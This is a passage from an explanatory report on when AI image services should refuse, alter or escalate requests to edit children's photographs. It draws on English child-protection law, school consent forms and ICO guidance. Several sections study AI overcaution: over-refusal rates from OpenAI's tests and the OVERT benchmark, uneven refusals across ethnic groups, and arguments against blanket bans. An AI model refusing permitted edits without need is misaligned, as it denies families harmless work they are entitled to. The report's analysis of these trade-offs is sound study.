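| 44 | There is reasonable cause to believe that significant harm is likely | A court may make an emergency protection order |
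| 38 | There are reasonable grounds for believing that the conditions in section 31 exist | A court may make an interim care order |
| 31 | The court is satisfied that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm | The court may place the child in the council's care |

A drastic step usually needs strong evidence, but it can rest on weaker evidence if it is urgent and ends soon. For example, a police officer can take a child from home without a full court hearing, but police protection can't last more than 72 hours, according to Devon County Council's advice to schools.

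To make a care order, the court must also find that the harm results from parenting below a reasonable standard, or from the child being beyond parental control. A stranger who altered a girl's photograph could hurt her badly, but that alone would not give a court grounds to take her from her parents.

### What does "likely" mean?

*In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996), usually called *Re H*, is the leading ruling on the word "likely" in these tests. It came from the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

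In 1993 a 15-year-old girl told the police that her mother's partner had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him of rape the following year. Nottinghamshire County Council still sought care orders for the three younger girls in the family, aged 13, eight and two, based only on the eldest girl's allegation. The judge was "more than a little suspicious" of the man and thought there was a real possibility she was telling the truth. But he did not find that the abuse had happened, and he refused the orders. The House of Lords upheld his decision by three votes to two.

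Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment for the majority, first considered how probable future harm has to be. He gave the example of someone going for a walk on Kinder Scout in Derbyshire who asks whether it is likely to rain. The walker wants to know whether there is a real risk of rain, even if a dry day is more probable. If "likely" meant "more likely than not", a court could do nothing for a child who faced an even chance of serious harm.

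He therefore read the word to mean a real possibility, one that it would be unreasonable to ignore given the nature and seriousness of the possible harm. On this reading, a small chance of rape could be enough when the same chance of a less serious harm would not be.

The council lost because the majority also required a prediction of future harm to rest on facts. A disputed fact counts only if the court finds it more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. In *Re H* the alleged abuse was the only reason to think the younger girls were in danger. The judge suspected that it had happened but declined to find that it had, so his suspicions couldn't support a prediction of harm.

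Lord Nicholls based this partly on the wording of the Act. Councils and courts can take the early steps on reasonable cause to suspect or believe, whereas the test for a care order is in "the language of proof, not suspicion". He also feared that parents would otherwise have to disprove allegations to keep their children. But he accepted that facts which seem trivial separately can together show a real possibility of harm.

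Lord Lloyd disagreed that each concern had to be proved separately. He imagined a case with three or four concerns, each supported by credible evidence but none by enough to prove abuse. He thought Parliament wanted the court to consider everything together and ask whether there was a serious risk.

Later cases have kept the majority's rule. Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings* (2008) reports that lawyers in *Re B* (2008) asked the Lords to accept a "real possibility" of past harm as enough, and that the Lords indicated they were not persuaded. In *Re J* (2013), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a prediction of future harm has to rest on findings.

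Another part of *Re H* lasted less well. Lord Nicholls said that serious allegations are usually less likely to be true, so a court should want stronger evidence for them. This could make the most dangerous cases the hardest to prove, and the council's barrister had made the same complaint about the lower courts' approach. In *Farewell to the Cogent Evidence Test*, the barrister Hayes (2008) presents *Re B* as the end of this demand for stronger evidence.

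### Do these thresholds apply to pictures?

An obvious objection is that a threshold designed for taking children from their parents has no bearing on image requests. Removal is among the most serious things a state can do to a family, and it can hurt the child as well. But a user who is refused an edited picture loses very little.

The objection is right about the levels. If an image service needed proof on the balance of probabilities before refusing, it would have to make pictures even when there was an estimated 40% chance that they would be used to humiliate a child. The definition of significant harm doesn't transfer well either. A fake picture of a boy wetting himself might not justify state intervention in his family, but a service should still refuse to make it.

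But the objection depends on the same principle as the law, that a more intrusive response needs stronger grounds. Refusing a picture is far less intrusive than removing a child, so it should need far less suspicion. The legal distinction between suspicion and fact becomes useful when an image company considers much more intrusive responses than refusal, such as closing an account or reporting its owner.

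Companies should also be more cautious about refusing because a refused user may get only a short message, whereas parents in care proceedings get a hearing and can appeal, as the parties in *Re H* did. An image service also applies the same rule to millions of people, while a court decides about one family at a time, so small injustices can add up.

### Matching the response to the grounds

A service has several options between making the picture and contacting the authorities. The grounds below apply the legal principle to image requests and are not part of any company's policy.

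| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | None | No real possibility that the picture would cause serious harm |
| Offer a safer version | A slightly different picture | A possible harm that a change to the picture would avoid |
| Ask a question | A short delay | Doubt about what the user wants the picture to show |
| Decline | One picture | A real possibility of serious harm that no safer version would avoid |
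| Send for human review | An employee sees private messages and family photographs | Specific facts that give reasonable cause to suspect misuse |
| Suspend the account | Loss of the service, and perhaps of saved work | Reasonable cause to believe that misuse has occurred, for a short suspension; facts established as more likely than not, for a permanent one |
| Report the user | Possible investigation by the police | Specific facts that point to an offence, or a legal duty to report |

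Refusing a request usually harms the user less than having an employee review it without the user's knowledge, because the review exposes the family's photographs to a stranger. A service may therefore refuse many requests that it has no good reason to show to an employee.

Reporting has the most serious consequences in the table, but it doesn't require the firmest evidence. When a company makes a report, it asks somebody with more information to investigate, as a council does under section 47, whereas it treats the matter as settled when it imposes a permanent ban. Requiring proof first would often be pointless, because the company can't search a house or interview a child.

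A company needs to separate its facts from its guesses before it uses the stronger responses. It can establish what a user typed, whether an upload matched a known abuse image, and how many times the service has already refused similar requests. A classifier's "child" label is weaker evidence, because many of these labels may be wrong and even a correct one isn't evidence of the user's motive.

Lord Lloyd's approach suits a refusal better than the majority's. If an instruction is odd, the picture looks copied from a school website and the user won't say who the child is, the service can consider all three together without proving any misconduct. The majority's approach is better for a permanent ban, because an innocent user shouldn't have to disprove a company's suspicions to recover years of saved pictures.

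### A rule for deciding when to refuse

The earlier formula for doubts about a person's age also works for doubts about a whole request. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of fulfilling a harmful request, and *B* the cost of refusing a harmless one. By the same reasoning as before, refusing is the better choice when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose fulfilling a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so *H* is 1,000 and *B* is 1. The threshold is then 1/1,001, so the service should refuse if it thinks more than about one in a thousand requests of this kind are harmful.

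This resembles Lord Nicholls's reading of "likely", since in both cases a graver harm lowers the probability needed to act. The service should refuse once *p* is above about 1% if *H* is 100, or about 0.01% if *H* is 10,000.

The same formula shows why a suspension needs stronger grounds than a refusal. Suppose the service has already refused a request and is now considering suspending the account. Suspension would prevent further harm of 1,000 if the user is dangerous, but cause harm of 200 if the user is innocent. The threshold for suspension is 200/1,200, or about 17%. Someone who thinks a wrongful suspension is worse than that should set a higher threshold.

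### What the rule leaves out

Nobody can measure *H* as they would a financial loss. Setting it at 1,000 means judging one harmful picture of a child to be as bad as a thousand disappointed parents. At that value, the rule favours allowing a type of request that is harmful one time in 2,000 (0.05%). In a million such requests, the service would make 500 harmful pictures to spare 999,500 people a refusal. Anyone who finds that unacceptable either thinks *H* should be higher or rejects this kind of trade altogether, and calculation can't settle which view is right.

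*B* also varies. A refusal may mildly annoy someone who wants a silly hat added to a toddler's photo, but it could upset a father who is trying to repair the only good photograph of a son who has died. A service that uses the same *B* for both will be too strict with the father.

Estimating *p* is also difficult. A company seldom learns what people did with the pictures its model made. Even if it could check 10,000 requests from a group in which 0.1% are harmful, it would expect to find only about ten harmful ones, and chance alone could easily make that five or fifteen. A model can't reliably tell a request with a 0.05% chance of harm from one with a 0.2% chance, although these fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A company will therefore have to set rules for broad types of request and let the model look for details that make a particular request much more or less worrying.

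The formula also holds only if a refusal prevents the harm. If four in five refused users got the same picture from another service, refusing would prevent only a fifth of the harm. The harm at stake would fall from 1,000 to 200, and the threshold would rise to about 0.5%. Some people would reject this adjustment because they think a company is responsible for the pictures it makes, whatever its competitors do. That position is reasonable, because a company that discounted the harm this way could use the worst service on the market as an excuse to lower its own standards.

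*Re H* shows a limit to the method. The judge thought there was a real possibility of repeated rape, so a calculation like this one could well have supported protecting the younger girls. The majority refused to decide that way, because Parliament had made proof a condition for taking children from their parents. Under the Act, a court can't weigh what would be best for the child until the council has met that condition.

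For image services, the equivalent condition should protect the child. A service should refuse to make a sexual picture of a real child, whatever it thinks the user's motive is. The formula could wrongly permit one if a user's impressive reason made *B* high enough. The picture would be abusive even if the user never showed it to anyone, so a low probability of further misuse does not justify making it.

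English law has absolute rules of this kind too. Enfield Council's *Model Child Protection and Safeguarding Policy* (2026) for schools states that children under 13 can never legally consent to sexual activity. A teacher who learns of such activity doesn't need to judge how willing the child was before reporting it.

### Three requests

The probabilities in these examples are invented, and the threshold is 0.1% throughout.

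A user uploads a photograph of a girl in school uniform and asks for a version in which she is naked. The service should refuse without estimating anything, because no purpose would make the picture acceptable. It should still refuse if the user says the request is a joke between friends. The 2026 schools guidance tells staff not to dismiss harmful behaviour between pupils as "banter", according to *Updates to Keeping Children Safe in Education* (Etherington, 2026).

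The company can also record the instruction, so it has grounds to do more than refuse. It should send the case for review and could suspend the account during the review. The user may be a man of 50 or a boy of 14, which matters for what happens next but not for the decision about the picture.

A user uploads a picture of a girl of about 11 in a winter coat and asks the service to dress her for the beach. Most people who ask for this probably want a cheerful holiday picture, but suppose one in 200 wants to sexualise the child. That is 0.5%, five times the 0.1% threshold, so the service shouldn't put her in a swimming costume.

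The service can still offer shorts and a T-shirt instead, which would satisfy most families and be much less useful to the one person in 200. If the user will accept only a swimming costume, the service should decline. A single request like this would not justify suspending the account.

Asking why the user wants the picture may help only a little. Suppose 95% of innocent users would say it was for a family album, and 90% of users who mean harm would say the same because it sounds respectable. That answer would lower the probability of harm only from 0.5% to about 0.47%. An answer helps much more if users who mean harm are unlikely to give it, or if it counts against the user. For example, if he says he doesn't know the girl, the service has a good reason to stop.

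Later messages can also add up in the way Lord Nicholls described. Suppose a user asks for shorter clothes, then a different pose, and then for the rest of the family to be removed. Each request may prove little on its own, but together they could give reasonable cause to suspect misuse, which is enough for human review.

A father who is still learning English uploads a picture of his eight-year-old son in a messy kitchen and asks the service to "shoot" the boy again in front of a white wall. A crude filter might treat this as a request for violence against a child, but a model that uses both the words and the photograph should interpret it as a request for a tidier portrait.

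Suppose the chance that he wants something violent is one in 20,000, or 0.005%. That is far below the threshold, so the service should make the portrait. If in doubt, it can ask whether he wants a plain background. That is much more useful than asking about the family album, because the answer determines what the picture will show, and a person with bad intentions who said yes would get only a photograph of a boy by a wall.

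### Should a service assume good intent?

xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" unless it had evidence to the contrary. School staff learn an almost opposite habit. An older edition of the schools guidance from the Department for Education advised them to maintain an attitude of "it could happen here". In February 2026, the Department for Education put the same phrase among the core principles in its draft quick-reference guide for staff.

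Assuming good intent works well for the father with the messy kitchen but fails in the other two cases. In the first of those, the user's intentions don't matter, so looking for evidence of them would waste time. In the second, the first message may contain no evidence of bad intent, so a model that followed the instruction literally would make the swimming-costume picture. If it did the same for a thousand similar requests, about five of the pictures would go to people who wanted to sexualise a child. The instruction treats a lack of evidence about the user as a reason to proceed, but an image service nearly always lacks that evidence.

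The schools' maxim, "it could happen here", is better suited to the clothing request because it encourages staff to consider an explanation they would prefer not to believe. A company could do damage by taking it to mean that every user is probably an abuser. In schools, a teacher who follows the maxim stays alert and passes concerns to the safeguarding lead, without accusing every parent.

An image service usually has nobody who can find out more before the user expects an answer. If it is as alert as schools are but can't check its concerns as they can, it will refuse many requests because of vague worries. This is a good reason to prefer a safer version of the picture where one exists.

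The case for good faith is stronger than the failure of Grok's rule might suggest. Most people who upload a child's picture presumably want something harmless. If a service refused every request of a type that was harmful one time in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 refusals would go to innocent people, who would be right to resent any suggestion that they had done something wrong.

Some groups will probably also attract more suspicion than others. A father might attract more than a mother asking for the same edit. People writing in a second language may use phrases that trigger a filter, and families may dress their children in clothes that a model misreads. The 2026 guidance on cooperation between agencies expects practitioners to challenge racism and discrimination, according to the Department for Education. An image company should at least test whether it refuses some groups more often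 than others, because someone who gets one unfair refusal can't tell whether it is part of a pattern.

A service can avoid much of this unfairness by judging the requested picture instead of guessing about the person asking for it. If it refuses to put any real 11-year-old in a swimming costume, it doesn't have to decide whether a father seems less trustworthy than a mother. Some innocent parents still won't get the picture they wanted, but the service can offer to show the child in shorts and a T-shirt without asking the parents to prove who they are.

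## Who can consent to the editing of a child's picture?

A mother putting her son's photograph on a birthday card will probably assume that the decision is hers. Schools and clubs mostly leave decisions about young children's pictures to parents too, but they ask for consent to particular uses, record the answer and let the parent change it. An image service normally has only the user's word that anyone consented.

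### How schools ask for permission

LESAS's *Image Use Policy Template and Guidance*, which Kent County Council's education safeguarding advisers updated in June 2026, includes a sample consent form with nine yes-or-no questions. A parent can answer separately for uses such as a classroom display, the school's website and the local newspaper. The parent signs the form, which also has a line for the child's signature "if appropriate".

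Kent's form stays valid for as long as the child attends the school. The form in Safeguarding Warwickshire's *Taking photographs and recording film images of children and young people* (2025) expires after one calendar year. Annual forms mean more paperwork, but the school is more likely to learn of a change at home. For example, a mother who has left a violent partner may no longer want her child's face and school badge online.

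Parents can withdraw consent at any time under either form. According to the Department for Education's guide *Taking and using photos and videos, and using CCTV in schools*, the school must then stop using the picture and delete it, unless it has a separate legal ground for keeping it. A new purpose may need new consent. If parents agreed to classroom photographs in September and the school later plans a video montage for a performance, it has to check whether the original consent covers the montage.

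Sometimes the adults disagree about consent, or the adult who lives with the child has no authority to give it. If one parent agrees and the other refuses, LESAS tells schools to treat the disputed use as refused. Consent is more complicated in foster care. *Photographing children*, written for Greater Manchester's safeguarding partnership, says parental consent is essential before anyone stores or publishes a picture of a child in care. *Photography and filming in sports and activities*, advice to clubs from the children's charity NSPCC, accepts consent from anyone with parental responsibility, and gives the carer and the council as examples.

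Schools can also record a refusal and then overlook it. *Don't get caught out when it comes to pupil photos* (Laing, 2020) describes two primary schools that the ICO reprimanded over class photographs. One sent a local newspaper a picture that included two pupils whose adoptive parents had refused to let the school share their images. The other sent its picture only to parents, but the picture included a child whose adoptive parent had objected in writing.

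Permission to use a child's picture often isn't consent in the legal sense. The ICO expects most state-funded schools to rely on their public duties instead, tell families what they plan to do and let them opt out. The ICO's *Taking photographs* gives the example of Dominic, a pupil who lets his school print his picture in its prospectus and later decides he dislikes it. The school keeps the picture out of future materials, but it doesn't necessarily have to recall the printed copies. An image service has the same problem with pictures that users have already saved, but it doesn't know how many copies exist or who has them.

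### Do schools need to show pupils' faces?

After blackmailers used pictures from a school's website, the UK Online Harms Early Warning Working Group, made up of 13 British charities and public bodies, published new advice in May 2026, *Protecting your setting's images from AI manipulation and abuse*. Its main question for schools is whether they need pictures of pupils at all, or could show what they do without pupils' faces.

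If a school uses pupils' pictures, the group suggests avoiding face-on shots and full names. Photographs from a distance or over a pupil's shoulder are harder to misuse. The group also recommends lowering the resolution, removing hidden data such as the location, and checking published pictures every term or twice a year. Parents should renew their consent regularly, for example each year or when the child moves to a new stage, by signing a new form after the school has explained how people misuse pictures with AI. Children who are old enough to decide should also give their own consent.

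The Welsh Government's *Guidance to support schools with learner image security* allows schools to publish a name without a picture or a picture without a name. Webwise's *Image Guidance for Schools*, which draws on a British group's text, gives Irish schools similar advice.

None of this makes a picture safe. The NSPCC warns that a club badge, a mobility aid or the people nearby may still identify a child whose face is blurred. The working group also suggests that schools consider watermarks, but Evans (2026) reports in *Say cheap* that parents already use AI to remove watermarks from school photographers' previews.

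Many schools value these pictures. Aidos' *In Plain Sight* (2026) is a survey of 500 British headteachers, in which 94% said photography mattered to their school's culture, identity and reputation, though 54% were considering removing identifiable photographs of pupils. Aidos sells software that alters pupils' faces to make them unidentifiable, so it benefits from both findings. Still, it is easy to believe that heads want to show off a girl who has just won the county 800 metres, and that she would like to be seen.

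Claire Archibald, a lawyer who advises schools, told Schools Week that there shouldn't be a "sweeping removal of all imagery", and the NSPCC doesn't think most sports organisations need a ban. The working group didn't ask for a ban either, although Schools Week's *Heads ask for more help* (2026) said it recommended that all schools remove identifiable pictures from their websites. Following its actual advice takes little away from a photograph of a chemistry lesson, which can show the back of a pupil's head. A photograph of a prizewinner loses most of its purpose if it doesn't show the child's face, so a password-protected page for parents is a better compromise.

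In the same survey, only 43% of the heads said their consent process addressed the risk of AI deepfakes, which is a reason to doubt many of the consents that schools already hold. A parent who ticked "website" on a consent form in 2021 probably expected other parents to look at photos of sports day.

### The child's own say

Three articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child are relevant to a child's picture. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official decisions about her. Article 12 gives her the right to express her views and have adults give them weight according to her age and maturity. Article 16 protects her privacy.

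Every eligible country has ratified the convention except the United States, where all six image companies compared earlier are based. The convention binds governments, so a company can't breach it directly, but it influences the rules companies have to follow. Children in Scotland (2018), a charity responding to draft ICO guidance, cited Article 16 and asked the regulator to put more emphasis on children's rights.

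These rights can conflict. A nine-year-old may badly want her face on the school website while her adoptive parents fear that a violent relative will find it. Under Article 12 the adults should listen to her, but they don't have to do what she asks.

Under British data protection law, the rights over a recognisable picture belong to the child, even when a parent exercises them for her. The age at which she can act for herself depends on the purpose:

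- At about 12, she may be able to use her own data rights, for example by asking a school to take down a photograph. ICO's *Does the data protection law stop me taking photographs of my children* gives this age as a guideline. In Scotland it is the usual presumption, according to ICO's *What data protection rights do children have*.
- At 13, she can agree to an online service's use of her information, if the service relies on consent. ICO's *Using children's information* adds that her consent is invalid if she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to.
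- From about 13, schools should consider asking her directly about photographs, in the Department for Education's view.
- At 16, she can consent for herself to a sports club's photographs if she clearly understands the request, according to the NSPCC.

Outside Scotland, the test is how much the particular child understands. The ICO's *Capacity of children and young people* calls this "Gillick competence", a term from medical law. A teacher who knows a 12-year-old can make a fair attempt at judging her understanding, but an image service can at best estimate her age.

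A child can refuse at a younger age than she can consent. A five-year-old can say that she doesn't want her picture taken, even though she can't weigh up the risks of a public website. *Photography & Filming Media Release Consent Form*, from the National Society, the Church of England's education charity, lets a child refuse at any point after a parent has agreed. One refusal is also enough under Kent's rule for parents who disagree.

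Image services could copy this approach. If a user mentions that the girl in the picture hates having her pictures edited, the service has a good reason to stop. "She's fine with it" should count for little because, as with claims about age, a user might lie to get the picture, and falsely saying that she objects wouldn't help them do that.

### What consent can cover

Agreeing to a photograph doesn't mean agreeing to an AI edit of it. The NSPCC states this and tells clubs not to let staff upload children's pictures to AI tools that the club hasn't checked and approved. One reason is that an upload may send the picture to another company, which could keep copies or use it for training. An image service that refuses an edit has already received the picture, so it should also delete the upload unless it has to keep it as evidence.

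A parent can reasonably agree to a birthday card, or to a cartoon of her son as an astronaut. Nobody, including the boy, can agree to a sexual picture of him, because it would be illegal in the UK even with consent. A service therefore shouldn't ask about consent in response to a sexual request, because asking would imply that consent could make the picture acceptable.

A parent's authority also covers only the child's interests in the picture. Steve Murray, an intellectual property lawyer, points out in *AI is normalising the theft of school photos* (2026) that the photographer owns the copyright in a school portrait. A mother who removes the watermark to avoid paying about £25 may have the right to decide about her daughter's image, but she still needs the photographer's permission. Murray's firm is considering a class action against AI platforms over such edits. *Parents Are AI-Generating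 Pictures of Their Kids* (Wilkins, 2026) describes parents who give ChatGPT pictures of their children to get a substitute for a school photograph. If the parent took the original picture, no school photographer holds copyright in it.

### Four users who say they have permission

Suppose a woman uploads a picture of a boy, says he is her son and asks for a birthday card. The service should make the card, and her claim hardly matters, because the card would be just as harmless if she were his aunt. If she asked for something that could seriously harm him, being his mother wouldn't make it safe. LESAS reminds schools that most abused children know their abuser.

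The claim matters most for pictures that are fine with the family's agreement and intrusive without it, such as an advertisement for a local gym that shows the boy's face. Most of the intrusion comes from publishing the picture, and the service usually can't see whether that happens. According to the ICO, data protection law doesn't apply to a parent who keeps a picture in the family album, but it may apply if she posts it publicly. The parent's exemption doesn't cover the company, and the ICO is already investigating xAI under the same law.

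A teacher who says she has permission to edit a picture may be sincerely mistaken. She might hold 28 signed forms that allow class photographs on the school website, and upload one to make a cartoon for the newsletter. None of the nine questions on Kent's form is about AI editing. The closest covers sharing pictures with approved outside companies for purposes the school must list. The Department for Education tells schools to check that their permissions cover AI tools. A school could add a question about AI editing to its form, so that it knows which parents have refused. It could also use its own account with the image company, so that the company knows which institution is responsible.

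A 15-year-old editing a picture of himself has the best claim to decide. He is old enough to agree to an online service's use of his data, and few people would think he needs a parent's permission to brighten a selfie. Google bans under-18s from editing uploaded pictures, which rules out even this harmless use. Even so, his consent can't make a sexual image acceptable. He also may not be consenting freely, since a blackmailer could be telling him what to make. This is another reason to apply the ban on sexual images to self-portraits as strictly as to any other picture.

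A classmate who says "she said I could" may also be telling the truth, because friends often edit pictures of each other. But the girl agreed, at most, to whatever he described to her, and she hasn't seen the result. The law offers her little help with ordinary edits. The Department for Education says that pupils' own photographs of their friends, at a school disco for example, usually count as personal use, which data protection law doesn't cover. The service should make only pictures that would do her no harm even if he were lying, such as one of the two of them in party hats.

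### Can a service check?

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the user | The user has claimed to have permission | Whether the claim is true | Very low |
| Proof of identity | Who the user is | The user's relationship to the child | The company, or a firm it hires, handles the user's passport or licence |
| Proof of parenthood, such as a birth certificate | Someone registered the user as a parent | Court orders since then, the other parent's view, the user's intentions | Documents about the child as well as the adult |
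| Live face match with the account holder | The user is probably the person in the picture | Anything about pictures of other people; whether somebody is pressuring the user | Biometric data, often a child's |
| Approval from the account of the child or a parent | Somebody with access to that account agreed to this picture | Who was really using the account | A record of family links; young children have no account |

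Sports clubs have already tried something like the declaration. In *Photography by parents and spectators at events*, the Child Protection in Sport Unit (CPSU) considers whether organisers should register people who want to take photographs. It warns that a register without a robust identity check won't help identify anyone later, and that registering may make someone with bad intentions appear to have official permission.

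A tick box on an image service has similar weaknesses. It may make an honest user think about the other children in the picture, and a false declaration gives the company a clearer reason to close the user's account. But the service shouldn't make a riskier picture because the user ticked the box.

Proof of parenthood would be much better evidence, but it might not be enough. In the earlier request to put an 11-year-old in a swimming costume, one user in 200 meant harm and the threshold for refusing was 0.1%. Suppose 80% of the innocent users and 20% of the harmful ones were the girl's parents. Among proven parents, the chance of harm would then be about 0.13%, so the service should still refuse. If only 10% of the harmful users were parents, the chance would be about 0.06%, which is below the threshold. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To verify parenthood,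 the company would have to collect documents from a very large number of families, most of whom want something like a birthday card.

A face match suits the 15-year-old better than anyone else, since he is both the user and the person in the picture. It would have to use a live picture from his camera, because otherwise a classmate could open an account with a photograph of him. The Department for Education advises schools to avoid CCTV with live facial recognition because biometric data puts pupils' rights at high risk. Comparing one boy with his own photograph is much less intrusive than scanning a corridor, but it is still a lot to ask of a child who wants to brighten a selfie. The company should make the face match optional and delete the face data straight afterwards.

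Approval from the pictured person's account comes closest to real consent, because she could see the finished picture before the user received it. This might work well between two 17-year-olds. For a six-year-old, the service would have to ask a parent's account, and would again need to know who the parents were.

Refusals are difficult to enforce as well. School staff know their pupils' faces, so a school can keep a private list of those whom nobody may photograph. The Data Protection Commission's *What is the position regarding official photography of children at school events* suggests that Irish schools give children different-coloured stickers on sports days to show who may appear in pictures. An image service would need facial recognition to apply a similar list, so the children with most reason to fear being traced would have to add their faces to a database. Letting a family block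 a particular photograph by submitting its hash, as the IWF does with abuse images, would be safer, although it would not block a new picture of the same child.

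## Which edits should be allowed by default?

An image service usually can't check consent or motive, so it needs a default for edits to children's photographs. It could refuse every edit, allow everything that isn't sexual, or set different defaults for different kinds of edit.

### How a default differs from a ban

Protection by default comes from data protection law. Under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must not make someone's personal data accessible to an unlimited number of people unless that person acts to allow it.

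The ICO builds on this in its code for services that children use. Every optional use of a child's data starts switched off, and the child has to turn on each one separately. When she tries to relax a setting, the company should consider further checks, depending on the risk. It should generally let her relax the setting for one session only, and it shouldn't nudge her towards less privacy. New features also start with high privacy settings. If X had treated photographs of children this way, it would have kept them out of Grok's editing feature at launch.

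According to the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, the code's 15 standards "do not ban or specifically prescribe". The exception for a compelling reason puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. The ICO accepts that some protections should, like a ban, allow no exceptions. For example, if a company has to process data to prevent the sexual exploitation of children, it shouldn't offer a setting that turns this processing off.

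If users could relax the default themselves, they would control the setting while the child faced the risk. A switch labelled "allow edits of children" would protect nobody, because anyone who wanted a harmful picture would turn it on. The model should therefore relax the default only when the reason is clear from the edit itself, as when a user wants to repair a crease in an old print.

General Comment No. 25, by the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, explains how the children's rights convention applies online. The committee asks governments to require privacy and safety "by design" and to set high standards for all businesses that affect children, including those whose users are adults, so the standards cover a child who appears in somebody else's photograph. The committee also recognises that parents can threaten a child's privacy by sharing pictures of her, and that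 some parents are themselves a danger to their children.

But the committee also says that filters and other safety measures that restrict children's freedom of expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that children must be told the reasons in language they can understand. A 15-year-old who can't brighten a selfie could fairly object that a ban on editing pictures of children fails this test.

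The General Comment is guidance for governments, and campaigners are still pressing them to act on it. In March 2026, five years after the Comment was published, a coalition of more than 55 organisations and experts was calling for technology that is age-appropriate "by design and default", according to 5Rights' *Five years of General comment No. 25*.

### Should a service refuse every edit?

A blanket ban is fairly easy to enforce, because the service only has to recognise a child and doesn't have to work out what the edit would do to her. It is also hard to evade by inventing a reason for the edit, such as a sick grandmother or a school project, because the ban applies whatever the reason.

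A ban should also be more consistent. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested image models by sending them the same picture and instruction five times under identical conditions. Gemini refused much less often than GPT and was more consistent from one attempt to the next. Changes involving Asian or Hispanic identities also led to more refusals than those involving Black or White ones, so two families who wanted much the same thing could get different answers.

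Uneven refusals would be more serious if they left some children less protected. According to *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Meta's image model seemed less likely to refuse requests for sexualised pictures of Black girls than of White or Asian girls. The sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, so this needs more testing. A ban leaves less to the model's judgement, although the classifier that detects children can still work better for some groups than others.

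Evidence also suggests that protection has to cover the picture as well as the person using the tool. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have done. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. The researchers point out that the girls in Almendralejo never used the app that made fake nude images of them, so no control based on the user could have applied to them. They recommend restricting what the model will generate and verifying the consent of people in pictures.

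The researchers warn that their counts reflect what gets reported, and journalists are more likely to hear about fake nudes than about slow, private harms. A rule against undressing real people would have stopped the Almendralejo pictures and still let the girls' parents brighten a birthday photograph, so the case doesn't require a ban on all edits.

Joanne Jang argued against blanket refusals in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* in March 2025, when she led OpenAI's work on model behaviour. She wanted the company to concentrate on preventing real-world harm. Broad restrictions "always feel safest", she wrote, but they require small everyday pleasures to be justified against hypothetical disasters. She added that companies rarely count what people never get to make because of a restriction, and are bad at predicting how people will use a new tool.

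One of her examples was an earlier model that refused to make a person in a picture look heavier. The refusal implied that there was something offensive about being heavy.

Jang made an exception for children. She wrote that OpenAI chose to "play it safe" whenever a decision involved under-18s, and the company's ban on editing children's photographs began that same week. Her post therefore does not argue against the ban, but her point about uncounted losses also applies to children's photographs, because a company that bans edits never sees the school portraits it could have repaired.

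The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI had other motives for loosening its rules, including competition from the more permissive xAI and political pressure over content moderation. These motives don't make Jang's reasoning wrong, but they are a reason for caution about leaving the balance to companies, because a company can lose a paying user by refusing an edit but has no such commercial tie to the child in the photograph.

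Whether to ban edits to pictures of real children by default depends largely on whether a service can distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. A ban is the safer rule if it can't, but otherwise a ban stops families from making many harmless edits and adds little protection.

### What extra caution costs

In OpenAI's March 2025 tests, the downside of caution varied with the type of prompt. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to its other checks.

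| Test prompts | Forbidden output avoided | Permitted requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| From outside testers, all topics | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| From people, erotic content (364 examples) | 97.1% → 97.9% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| From people, violent, abusive or hateful content (1,266 examples) | 91.4% → 95.2% | 91.7% → 79.5% |
| Computer-generated, all topics | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
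| Resembling everyday use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

In the first row, the extra refusals cut forbidden output by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. If the two scores cover similar numbers of prompts, the service refused about five permitted requests for each forbidden picture it prevented. That is a good trade-off if the forbidden picture is a sexual image of a child, but a worse one if it is a mildly tasteless joke about a politician.

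The downside was greatest for violent, abusive and hateful content, where the service ended up refusing about one in five permitted requests. These refusals might affect, for example, a parent who wants a poster for a school production of *Macbeth*. For erotic content, the safety gain was about three examples in 364, which could easily be chance.

The last row shows three more wrongful refusals in every thousand, which ordinary users would hardly notice. But an average like that can hide a rule that affects one group, such as families. If a service refused every request involving children's photographs, and these made up 1% of its requests, its overall acceptance rate would fall by only about one percentage point.

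*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in other companies' models. It tested several leading image models on 4,600 harmless prompts that sounded risky and 1,785 harmful ones. The models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly).

How a company deploys a model can matter as much as the model itself. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts about individual privacy on the ChatGPT website, but only 7.5% through the developer interface.

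Those rates are far higher than in everyday use because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. They also tested models that are now old, using text prompts without uploaded photographs. No published study seems to measure how often services wrongly refuse edits of children's pictures. OpenAI gave no acceptance rates for permitted requests in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, so outsiders can't tell whether the trade-off has improved.

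### Offering a safer picture

Instead of refusing, a service can often make something close to what the user wanted. OpenAI took this approach with its language model GPT-5, which it trained to give as much help as it safely could. OpenAI reasoned that models trained only to comply or refuse perform badly when the user's intent is unclear, as it usually is with a child's photograph.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that works in a similar way. When OpenAI tested it with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But after the other checks, both modes were about equally safe, at 99.2% and 99.1%. The main difference was that the thinking mode more often gave the user an acceptable picture.

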